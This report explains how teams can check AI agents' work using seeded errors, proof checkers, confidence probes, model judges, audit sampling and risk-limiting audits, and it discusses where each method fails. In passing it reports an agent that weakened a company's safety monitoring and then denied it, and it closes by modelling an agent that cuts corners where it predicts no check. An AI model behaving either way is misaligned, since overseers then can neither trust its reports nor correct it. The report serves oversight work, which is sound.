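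Some teams may want the extra alertness that seeded errors can bring. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter. The students found more of the real targets when the session included 50 extra searches with feedback, at least half of which contained a known target. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the real ones, so seeding wrong digits would probably do little to help reviewers catch bad decisions. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of common targets with feedback raised false alarms in an earlier study. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

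Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors in the work and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to rank reviewers, reviewers will have a reason to hunt for whatever looks planted instead of reading the work.

### What a lower rate does to the checking plan

If a team's detection rate is half what it assumed for every kind of item, the order of checks stays the same and each check prevents half as much loss. The order can change if some rates fall more than others. Suppose the 12-of-40 result came from seeded decisions, so that d for decisions is 0.3 instead of the 0.6 in the supplier-cost table. An eight-minute check then prevents $180 of expected loss, or $22.50 a minute, which puts decisions below headline figures ($26.67). At the ends of the confidence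 interval, the value is about $14 or $34 a minute, so decisions could rank anywhere from second to fourth. Decisions still rank far above identifiers ($0.90) and stay in the 120-minute plan.

The same is true of the tool calls. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, checking one would prevent about $54 in losses, or $13.60 a minute instead of $70. That rate is probably too low for a four-minute check in which the reviewer opens the supplier's record and calls to confirm the account number. But it is a reasonable warning for a company whose reviewer only clicks "approve".

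A low detection rate is also a reason to change how people check. If the reviewer spends one more minute on each decision to write down their own answer first, and this raises the detection rate from 30% to 40%, the check prevents $240 in losses in nine minutes. That is $26.67 a minute, up from $22.50, so the slower check is a better use of the time.

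## Automatic checks and confidence scores as a filter for human review

Reviewers have time to check only part of the work, and they miss many of the errors in what they check. Software can check every item first and leave them a shorter list. The table ranks the available filters by how much a pass establishes about the work, strongest first.

| Filter | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that pass |
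|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check (test, lookup, proof checker) | An item and a rule or record to compare it with | Pass or fail | Anything the rule leaves out, such as a real invoice number from the wrong supplier |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Several answers to the same question | A measure of how much they differ | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Confidence | The agent's own estimate, or a reading of its internal activity | A score | Mistakes the agent is sure about |
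| Model judge | All or part of a run, with instructions | A verdict, sometimes with the faulty step | Mistakes the judge overlooks or would make itself |

Proof checkers are the most exact kind of automatic check, and they show most clearly what work remains for people.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean.

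AI has made it much quicker to formalize proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators to formalize a 145-page paper in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of code. Nobody has to read all the code to trust the reasoning, because Lean checks every step. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) says that humans then only need to check that the formal statement is the theorem people meant.

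Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what that job involves. It gives a short Lean definition named after Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a definition.

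Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If a mistake in stating a theorem makes it false, the mistake would soon come to light because no one could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

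The statement itself can be long. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. A person needs to read only the 5,600 or so lines (about 2%) that contain the definitions giving the statement its meaning. But Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases in the theorem.

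The Lean code that accompanies a mathematics paper sometimes proves a different result from the one in the paper's title. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see Lean code may wrongly assume that it covers the whole paper.

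Somebody also has to run the checker, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) released both versions of its proof about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two do not correspond. The formal proof, written in Lean, still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct. A mathematician who wants to reuse a written step has to check it separately.

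One safeguard is to settle the theorem's statement before the AI starts work. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a tool called Comparator that keeps the statement in one file and the solution in another, with a list of the axioms the proof may use. It can also run a second checker, which is useful because Lean has had a soundness bug, a type of bug that can let a false proof pass.

Most agent work has no formal proof, but the same division of labour applies. In the discount example, the company could have written its payment rule as a formal specification and used software to prove that the code follows it for every invoice and date. But if the specification counted the ten days from the day the invoice arrived, the proof would succeed and the company would still underpay its supplier.

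### Agreement between repeated runs

Few answers in a business report can be checked exactly, but a team can ask the agent the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. This takes computing time but very little of the reviewer's time.

A common measure is semantic entropy. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing, finds the share pᵢ of answers in each group, and computes

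H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the agent compares the three suppliers ten times and names B the cheapest in seven runs, A in two and C in one. The entropy is about 0.80, which suggests the reviewer should look at the comparison. If all ten runs name the same supplier, the entropy is zero.

But zero entropy doesn't mean the answer is right. If all ten runs make the mistake described earlier with Supplier C's units, they will all wrongly name C.

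Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested how well semantic entropy separated invented names, dates and citations from real ones in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model. It had an AUC of 0.71, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen invented detail as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

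### Internal and stated confidence

Probes did better in the same test. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as the model writes to estimate the chance that each word belongs to an invented detail. The simplest probe scored 0.87 and a more elaborate one 0.90, and neither required generating extra answers.

Probes need access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could also detect invented details in text from others, so a company might be able to check a closed model's report by running it through an open model with a probe. The probes learned from imperfect labels by Claude 4 Sonnet. In a check with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The main tests also used answers written from memory. An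 agent that copies a real number from the wrong row has not invented anything, so a probe may not flag the error.

Most users can only ask the agent how sure it is, and agents tend to be too sure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' predictions with their results on coding tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%, and all three overestimated their success. In one example, an agent put the chance of success at 72% before anyone had written any code, and a second agent monitoring the work put it at 78%.

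*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested was still overconfident to some degree. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools with noisy results, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. Developers can train models to give better confidence estimates, but according to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier methods did this for single answers and not for the outcome of a long task.

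An agent's account of its own actions can also be false. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 and ABC News reported, an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

### Turning a score into a review list

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 90% of the figures that an agent reports with 90% confidence should be correct. A badly calibrated score can still be useful if wrong items usually score lower than right ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but should not be read as probabilities until they have been recalibrated.

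To recalibrate a score, a team measures the actual error rate at each confidence level among items it has already checked. It can then use that rate as p in the formula for loss prevented per minute. The example below applies this method to the 190 ordinary figures in the supplier-cost report, using invented numbers. As before, an error costs $50, and a three-minute check has an 80% chance of finding it.

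| Review order | Stated confidence | Figures | Error rate implied by the score | Error rate in past checks | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 20 | 8% | 20% | $2.67 |
| Second | 97% | 30 | 3% | 9% | $1.20 |
| Third | 99% | 140 | 1% | 2% | $0.27 |

Taken literally, the agent's scores predict about four errors among the 190 figures. The past checks predict nine or ten.

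The reviewer had ten minutes left after the most valuable checks, enough to check three figures from the first group. Checking them would prevent $24 in losses, compared with $6 for three figures picked without the score. The gain is small because these figures don't matter much. Suppose one of the figures with 99% confidence would cause a $2,000 loss if it were wrong. Checking it would prevent $10.67 in losses per minute, four times as much as checking a figure from the first group, but a list sorted by confidence alone would put it near the bottom.

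### How well model judges find errors

A model judge can read a whole run and look for problems that no fixed rule covers. Its accuracy depends heavily on the information and instructions the team gives it.

*trajectory-judge* tested this by planting faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A small judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with four types of fault. But it hadn't detected the faults, because they didn't change the reply, and it would have flagged the clean runs just as often from the same text. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

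A team that tests a judge should therefore include clean runs and subtract the share of clean runs it flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. But the perfect result came from a simple, scripted setting, and judges do much worse on research and coding runs.

Four studies give an idea of how much worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested judges on TELBench, their collection of 1,000 deep-research runs. Qiu and colleagues used agent runs from HaluCheck, some with planted errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step where an error had been planted. Shen, Tang and colleagues tested the newest judges on failed coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026).

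| Test | What the judge had to do | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELBench | Mark every stretch of work that contains an error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the DRIFT method | F1 score of 55% |
| TELBench | Name the first error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the DRIFT method | 24% correct |
| HaluCheck, English | Decide whether a run contains an error | GPT-5.4 | 72% accuracy |
| HaluCheck, Chinese | Decide whether a run contains an error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% accuracy |
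| *Auditing Failure Attribution* | Name the step with the planted error | GPT-4.1 | 59% correct |
| *Auditing Failure Attribution* | Name the step with the planted error | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% correct |
| Shen and colleagues | Name the first mistake, scored here against the step that did most to lose the task | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 47 runs each |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged stretches that contain errors with the share of errors that the judge flagged. DRIFT automates the tracing of claims to their evidence described earlier for the snooker question. It helps a lot. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 22% and named the first error in 11% of runs. Even with DRIFT, the judge found on average only 41% of the errors in the 400 harder runs. Every run in TELBench contains an error, so these results don't show how often the judge would flag a run that has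 none.

HaluCheck includes clean runs. Its test set is balanced, so guessing would score about 50%, and several models did no better in Chinese.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, judges that named the wrong step mostly chose one that came too late, by a median of eight steps. A reviewer who follows up a flag should therefore read backward from it. The judges also did better when asked a single question. They found the right step only about 51% of the time when they also had to name the agent and the type of error and give a reason.

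Shen and colleagues tested where runs went wrong, rather than relying on opinion, by restarting a coding agent from many points in each failed run, about 331 times per run, and recording how often it then succeeded. They treated the step where the success rate fell most as the decisive one. At two-thirds of the steps that the four main judges named, the agent's chance of success did not fall at all. This part of the study covers only 47 runs by one fairly small model, but it suggests that the step a judge names is a poor guide to where to restart a run.

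GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Some of these may be real mistakes from which the agent recovered, but each flag takes a reviewer's time. Two older models flagged fewer successful runs but missed more failures. GPT-5.5 flagged four successful runs and found no mistake in 11 of the 47 failed ones, while o3 flagged three and found no mistake in 13. A human annotator flagged only one successful run but missed the problem entirely in seven of 30 failed runs.

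Some automatic checks only compare one claim with one source. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that breaks each sentence into small facts and compares them with a source text. If the source says that a mushroom grows in China and the answer says "northern China", the software marks only the word "northern". On 100 answers labelled by people, a version of this process had an F1 score of 87% for finding sentences with unsupported claims and 57% for marking the exact words. These marks can save the reviewer from searching the document, as long as the agent has cited the right one.

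### When a judge saves time and when it makes work

Having a judge screen AI work can save reviewers time, but when the judge wrongly rejects good work, the agent has to redo it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses queueing theory to determine when the time saved is worth the extra work. In its model, AI workers produce outputs, a judge screens some of them, and a person has to approve each output before release.

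Suppose 30% of an agent's outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the right outputs and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

of all outputs. Of those it accepts, 0.63/0.69, or 91%, are right, compared with 70% without screening. A person who can review 100 outputs a day can therefore approve about 91 instead of 70, but the agents have to produce about 145 outputs to supply them.

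The table applies the model to agents that can produce 100 outputs a day, with a judge that can screen 50. It assumes that more work is always waiting.

| Outputs people can review per day | Best use of the judge | Outputs approved per day | Approved without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Screen everything the agents produce | 27 | 21 |
| 60 | Screen 50 and send the rest straight to people | 49 | 42 |
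| 90 | Screen about 32 | 68 | 63 |
| 100 or more | Don't use it | 70 | 70 |

When people can review only 30 outputs a day, the agents have spare time to redo rejected work, and the judge raises the number approved by almost a third. When people can review 90, the agents are working at full capacity, and redoing a good output that the judge rejected takes time they could have spent on a new one, so it is better to leave part of the judge's capacity unused. If people can review everything, having the judge screen 50 outputs would lower the number approved from 70 to about 67.

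The same reasoning applies to choosing which tasks to screen first. A strict judge lets few bad outputs through but rejects many good ones, so it is most useful when reviewers are short of time. If the agents are the bottleneck, Lin and Zhang recommend first screening tasks on which the judge is lenient. A judge that accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones doesn't help in either case.

Teams that use agents are usually short of reviewers, so the first two rows will apply most often. The later rows could apply when each run takes hours or uses a lot of compute.

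In the model, people catch every error that reaches them, which is far too optimistic. If they caught 60%, reviewing 100 outputs without a judge would let through 12 wrong ones along with the 70 right ones. If the judge screened all 100 first, only two or three wrong outputs would get through, along with 63 right ones. The share of released work that is wrong would fall from about 15% to 4%. A judge can therefore be worth using for accuracy even when it doesn't save time.

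### Errors that agents, judges and people share

That calculation also assumes that people catch 60% of the errors the judge misses. They will probably catch fewer, because errors the judge misses may also be hard for people to spot. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

AI models overlap even more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same 1,000 items to nine models. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between the errors of any two judges was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

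9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The other seven votes therefore add very little, and a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader and found that both were wrong in many of the same places. Two closely related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, named the same step in 52 of the 57 coding runs that Shen and colleagues showed them, so asking both is hardly better than asking one.

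These studies compare judges with one another, but the agent is also a language model, often from the same family as its judge. If the agent misunderstands an instruction, a judge that misunderstands it the same way will approve the result. The judge may therefore catch a smaller share of the agent's real mistakes than of planted ones. A team can test this by adding its agents' past mistakes to the judge's queue, as it would for human reviewers.

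The team has to repeat its test of the judge when it changes agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent does not generally apply to another. Human labels on a random sample of runs can correct the judge's error counts, but the sample has to come from the agent now in use.

For a second filter, using different evidence matters more than coming from a different company. Three judges that read only the agent's notes could all accept the $438 cost for Supplier C, because the notes are consistent with the report. The range test, which compares the cost with last year's figure, rejects it.

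## Random samples: measuring what targeted checks miss

The ranked list and the automatic filters both send reviewers to work that looks risky or expensive. Neither shows how many errors remain in the work that looks fine, which takes a random sample to measure. Financial auditors can't read every transaction in a company's books either, and they have detailed rules for sampling.

### How auditors combine full checks with a sample

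The US standard on audit sampling is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of public companies. An auditor first decides how much error an account could contain without making the company's financial statements seriously wrong (the tolerable misstatement). The auditor then examines every item that is too important to leave to sampling, such as one where a single error could exceed that amount, and samples the rest. In the supplier-cost report, a human overseer would check every tool call, decision and headline figure, and sample the identifiers and ordinary figures.

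The size of the sample depends on how many errors the other safeguards would catch. Auditors express this with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises at all. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. AS 2315 splits detection risk in two: the chance that broad comparisons miss the error, and the chance that the detailed sample does. In one of its examples, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and expects the controls to miss half of serious errors and the comparisons to miss 30% of what remains. The sample's allowed chance of missing the error is then

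0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33

If the auditor can't tolerate an error rate of 5%, a sample needs 22 items, all of them correct, given the leeway the other safeguards provide. Without those safeguards, it would need 59.

For agent work, automatic checks can take the place of the company's controls, and the range test can take the place of the broad comparisons. But each factor must be the miss rate for errors that earlier safeguards missed. Suppose the range test misses 30% of all errors but 60% of those the automatic checks missed. The sample's allowance then falls to 0.17, and the sample must grow from 22 items to 35. Since judges and people tend to miss the same errors, the higher miss rate is usually the better guess.

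The model also assumes that auditors almost never overlook an error in an item they examine. Paragraph .11 of AS 2315 calls the risk of such oversights nonsampling risk and says that good planning and supervision can make it negligible. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 (PCAOB, 2026) changes only the wording of that paragraph and leaves the rest of AS 2315 as it is (PCAOB, 2024).

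People who check agents' work miss so many errors that the sample sizes need correcting to account for them.

### How many clean items are enough

If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the reviewer needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

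A reviewer who catches a fraction d of errors finds errors in a fraction pd of the items, so pd replaces p in the formula.

| Claim supported if the reviewer finds no errors | Reviewer catches every error | Catches half | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate under 10% | 29 | 59 | 99 |
| Error rate under 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| Error rate under 1% | 299 | 598 | 998 |

The PCAOB gives a matching example in which 60 items with no deviations are enough for a tolerable rate of 5%, and two or more deviations are a bad sign. With two deviations in 60, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

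These numbers are large for one report. The supplier-cost reviewer had ten minutes left, enough to trace three ordinary figures. If all three are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 63%. To support a claim that this report's error rate is under 5%, the reviewer would have to trace 49 of its 190 figures (fewer than 59, because the sample is a large share of the total). That would take 147 minutes, more than the whole budget.

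It is better to pool checks across similar reports. Checking three figures from each of 20 reports gives a sample of 60, and the result describes the agent's reports in general instead of any one of them. The pool should not mix reports from before and after a change of model or instructions.

A sample drawn from a report also can't reveal what the agent left out. An auditor checks for missing sales by sampling shipping documents, because those sales won't be in the sales records. The reviewer can likewise draw a few invoices from the accounting system and check that the report includes each one.

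### Why items from one run count for less

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In the earlier example, all 120 identifiers came from one supplier file, which might be the wrong one, so checking 59 of them would reveal no more than checking one.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians measure the similarity of items within a group by a correlation ρ, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for items that are always right or wrong together. If a reviewer takes m items from each run, the sample is worth roughly the total number of items divided by

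1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.2, checking three items from each of 20 runs gives about as much information as checking 43 independent items. Checking 20 items from each of three runs is also 60 checks, but it gives only about as much information as 12 independent items. Spreading the checks over many runs takes more of the reviewer's time, since each new run takes a few minutes to understand, but it is usually worth it.

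### Selecting by the dollar

If every payment has the same chance of being selected, the sample will consist mostly of small payments, so monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance instead. Suppose an agent has prepared $600,000 of supplier payments and the company can tolerate $30,000 of error. To be 95% confident that the error is within that limit if the sample contains no errors, the auditor divides $30,000 by 3, which is −ln(0.05) rounded. This gives a sampling interval of $10,000, so the auditor selects $600,000 / $10,000 = 60 dollars and checks the payments that contain them.

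Software lists the payments with a running total and picks a random starting point between $1 and $10,000. It selects the payment that contains that dollar, then the payment that contains every ten-thousandth dollar after it. With a start of $3,700, the list begins like this:

| Payment | Amount | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | $2,500 | |
| B | $4,000 | $6,500 | $3,700 |
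| C | $1,200 | $7,700 | |
| D | $14,000 | $21,700 | $13,700 |
| E | $900 | $22,600 | |
| F | $3,000 | $25,600 | $23,700 |

Payment D was certain to be chosen, as is any payment of $10,000 or more. Payment A had a 25% chance. A payment of $20,000 or more is chosen at least twice, so the reviewer may have fewer than 60 payments to check.

Suppose payment F is $600 too high, or 20% of its amount. The auditor assumes that 20% of the $10,000 it represents is also wrong, so the best estimate of total error is $2,000. But under the usual formula, the Stringer bound, the upper limit rises from $30,000 to about $33,500, so this one error is enough to exceed the tolerance. A team that expects an occasional error of this size should start with about 67 selections.

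Auditors need these special formulas because errors in accounts are typically zero or small but can be large. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that this pattern can make standard approximations very inaccurate, and that errors in vote counts cause the same problem.

The method is weak at finding amounts that are too low. In the units mistake described earlier, the agent recorded Supplier C's cost as $438 instead of $438,000, which gives the item only about a 4% chance of selection. The reviewer should run the range test on every item first, or select by last year's amounts.

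### Checking more where errors vary more

Auditors can also reduce the sample by sorting items into similar groups and sampling each group separately. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman popularised a rule for dividing the sample, under which each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of what the auditor measures. For a simple right-or-wrong check, that is

N × √(p(1 − p))

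Suppose a month's reports contain 2,000 sentences that draw on one source, with an error rate of about 1%, and 1,000 that combine several, with an error rate of about 20%. The formula gives 199 for the first group and 400 for the second, so of 150 checks, 50 should go to the single-source sentences and 100 to the others, even though the single-source group is twice as large. The estimate of the overall error rate is then as precise as one from about 256 checks spread at random over all 3,000 sentences.

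If one kind of check takes longer, the reviewer should divide its share by the square root of the time per check. To estimate dollars lost, the reviewer would use the standard deviation of the loss. The error rates are guesses at first, so it makes sense to give every group a minimum number of checks, even groups that seem free of errors.

### Projecting findings to the rest

Suppose the 150 checks find one error among the 50 single-source sentences and 18 among the 100 others. That is 19 errors in 150, or 12.7%, which is far above the error rate for the whole month because the reviewer deliberately checked more of the error-prone sentences.

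The reviewer can correct it using the known selection probabilities. Each single-source sentence had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, so an error found in one counts as 40. Each of the other sentences had a 1 in 10 chance, so an error found in one counts as 10. The total is 1 × 40 + 18 × 10 = 220 errors in 3,000 sentences, or 7.3%.

Targeted checks have no such probabilities. PCAOB's *AS 1105* therefore says that results from items picked for their size or risk "cannot be projected to the entire population." The same limit applies to items that software flags. According to PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), auditors sometimes run software over every transaction in an account, mostly to identify risks. Reading all the flagged transactions gives auditors no information about errors the software missed.

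A team can keep its targeted checks and still get a usable estimate in two ways. It can count the errors in the targeted items exactly and sample only from the rest, as auditors do. Or it can give every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for risky items, and weight the results. Either way, a random number generator has to make the selection. AS 2315 also allows "haphazard" selection, where a person picks items without a plan, but the selection probabilities are then unknown, so the results can't be weighted.

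Very low selection probabilities make the error estimate unstable. If an item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked and turns out to be wrong, it adds 1,000 errors to the estimate. In most months the sample includes no such item, and the estimate is too low.

### Combining a model's scores with human checks

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a few human checks to correct a model judge's scores for all the items:

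estimated error rate = average judge score over all items + average of (human result − judge score) over the checked items

For example, suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 items as wrong. Reviewers check 200 items at random and find 20 wrong. The judge missed ten of these and flagged six correct items. The correction is (10 − 6)/200, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 10%.

The reviewers' sample alone also gives 10%, so the judge improves only the precision of the estimate, and this judge improves it little. The standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points to 2.0. It falls to about 1.8 if the team gives the judge's scores a little over half their full weight, which a later version of the method does automatically. A judge that missed two errors and wrongly flagged two correct items would lower the standard error to about 1.0. Without a judge, the team would need about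 800 human checks to get that precision.

The correction works however bad the judge is, as long as the checked items are a random sample. But it also depends on the human checkers' verdicts being right, so the result is still biased if the checkers miss many errors.

Active inference also lets the judge influence which items people check. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, proposes checking more items where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. The idea resembles Neyman's rule, except that it concentrates on items where the judge is likely to be wrong. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) gives the formula for a batch of N items:

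estimate = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ)) × ξᵢ / π(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is the model's score for an item, yᵢ is the human result, and π(xᵢ) is the item's chance of being checked. ξᵢ is 1 if someone checked the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π applies the same weighting as in the month's reports above.

When the judge is confident and wrong, a single error can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the judge gives a figure a 2% chance of being wrong, so the figure has only a 5% chance of a human check. If someone checks it and finds an error, the formula's correction is 0.98/0.05, which adds almost 20 errors to the estimated total. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy and the confidence intervals wide. This is a concern for reviewers because agents and judges are often overconfident.

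*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses each item to check from everything still unchecked and can update the model after every human result. Earlier sequential methods went through the items in a fixed order and could not return to one they had skipped. The new method also mixes in some uniform random selection, so that no remaining item's chance of being chosen gets too close to zero.

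On eight datasets, it was more efficient than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of settings. The results were mixed against plain random sampling and prediction-powered inference, and the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimate worse. A team with a few hundred checks to spend should therefore probably start with a random sample and the simple correction. The team can use those checks to find out whether the judge's uncertain items are the ones it gets wrong, and if so, shift later checks toward them.

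### Stopping when the answer is clear

So far the reviewer has fixed the sample size in advance. The usual formulas don't allow for a reviewer who looks at the results along the way and stops once they seem clear. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if a researcher runs a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the overall false-alarm rate is about 19%.

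Risk-limiting audits solve this problem. Election officials use them to check a reported result by hand-counting randomly chosen ballots until there is strong evidence that the right candidate won, or until they have counted everything. One version selects batches of ballots in proportion to how many votes could be wrong in each. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives the number of draws as

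ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − M/E)

where P is the desired chance of finding a problem, M is the amount of error that would change the outcome, and E is the most error there could be. With P at 95%, M at $30,000 and E at $600,000, the answer is 59, almost the same as in monetary-unit sampling. The 2009 paper adds that such calculations assume somebody will investigate any batch that looks badly wrong, so a random sample does not replace targeted checks.

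*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to company accounts. The audit estimates the share of money that is misstated, to within a chosen margin and with a chosen confidence. After the auditor checks each transaction, software recalculates the range of plausible values for that share, and the auditor stops when the range is narrow enough. The method remains valid however often the auditor looks at the range.

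It works like a series of bets. For every possible value of the misstated share, such as 3%, the software starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against that value. If the value is true, the bets are fair, and there is at most a 5% chance that the dollar will ever grow to $20. If it reaches $20, the software rules that value out. The remaining values form the range.

AI scores can speed this up. If the auditor knows the scores are accurate, the best approach is to select transactions in proportion to amount times score. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor selects by amount alone and uses the scores only to reduce noise in the estimate. The software then uses the results to set how much weight the scores get, and ignores them if they are useless. In simulations, selecting by amount needed fewer checks than uniform selection, especially when a few transactions held most of the money,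 and good scores reduced the number further. The method assumes that a transaction can't be wrong by more than its recorded amount, so it too would be a poor way to find a $438,000 cost recorded as $438.

### How large the random share should be

Checking a fixed percentage of items is a poor rule, because the sample size needed depends on the claim the team wants to support. The total number of items has almost no effect unless it is very small. Suppose the team reviews 20 supplier reports a quarter at 120 minutes each, for a total of 2,400 minutes. Sixty checks of three minutes each take 180 minutes, or 7.5% of that budget. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the team needs 119 checks, which take 15%. With 100 reports a quarter, 119 checks would take 3%. Clustering within runs raises all these shares somewhat.

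The cost of random checks also depends on what they replace. In the 120-minute plan, they replace low-value checks on identifiers. In a 60-minute plan, the reviewer would have to drop a check on a decision, which gives up $360. Random checks therefore cost least when the review already covers the most valuable items.

Tax authorities make the same trade-off with much more at stake. In 2007, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced yearly random audits of about 13,000 individual returns, roughly 1% of the almost 1.4 million it was auditing each year. It had cancelled an earlier random survey in 1995 after objections to the cost and the burden on taxpayers, and then spent more than a decade choosing which returns to audit with formulas based on 1988 data. An agent's error rates can also go out of date, sometimes within months, when its developer releases a new model.

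The 2022 study with the IRS described earlier gave tax returns known but unequal chances of selection, to balance revenue against learning. A team reviewing agents can do the same, and can raise the share of purely random checks for a few weeks after any change to the model, its tools or its instructions.

A random check is worth doing only if its result could change a decision. For the supplier-cost reviewer, the result would rarely change the order of checks, because that order stays the same even if any one estimate is off by a factor of ten. But the result could well change whether the company releases the 300 unchecked details.

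### When the agent can predict its checks

All of this assumes that errors are accidental. If an agent can tell which work people will check, and its training has rewarded it for passing checks, it may do that work carefully and cut corners elsewhere. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game.

Suppose cutting a corner gains the agent g if nobody notices and costs it b if somebody does. With a check probability q and a detection rate d, the average payoff is

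g(1 − qd) − b × qd

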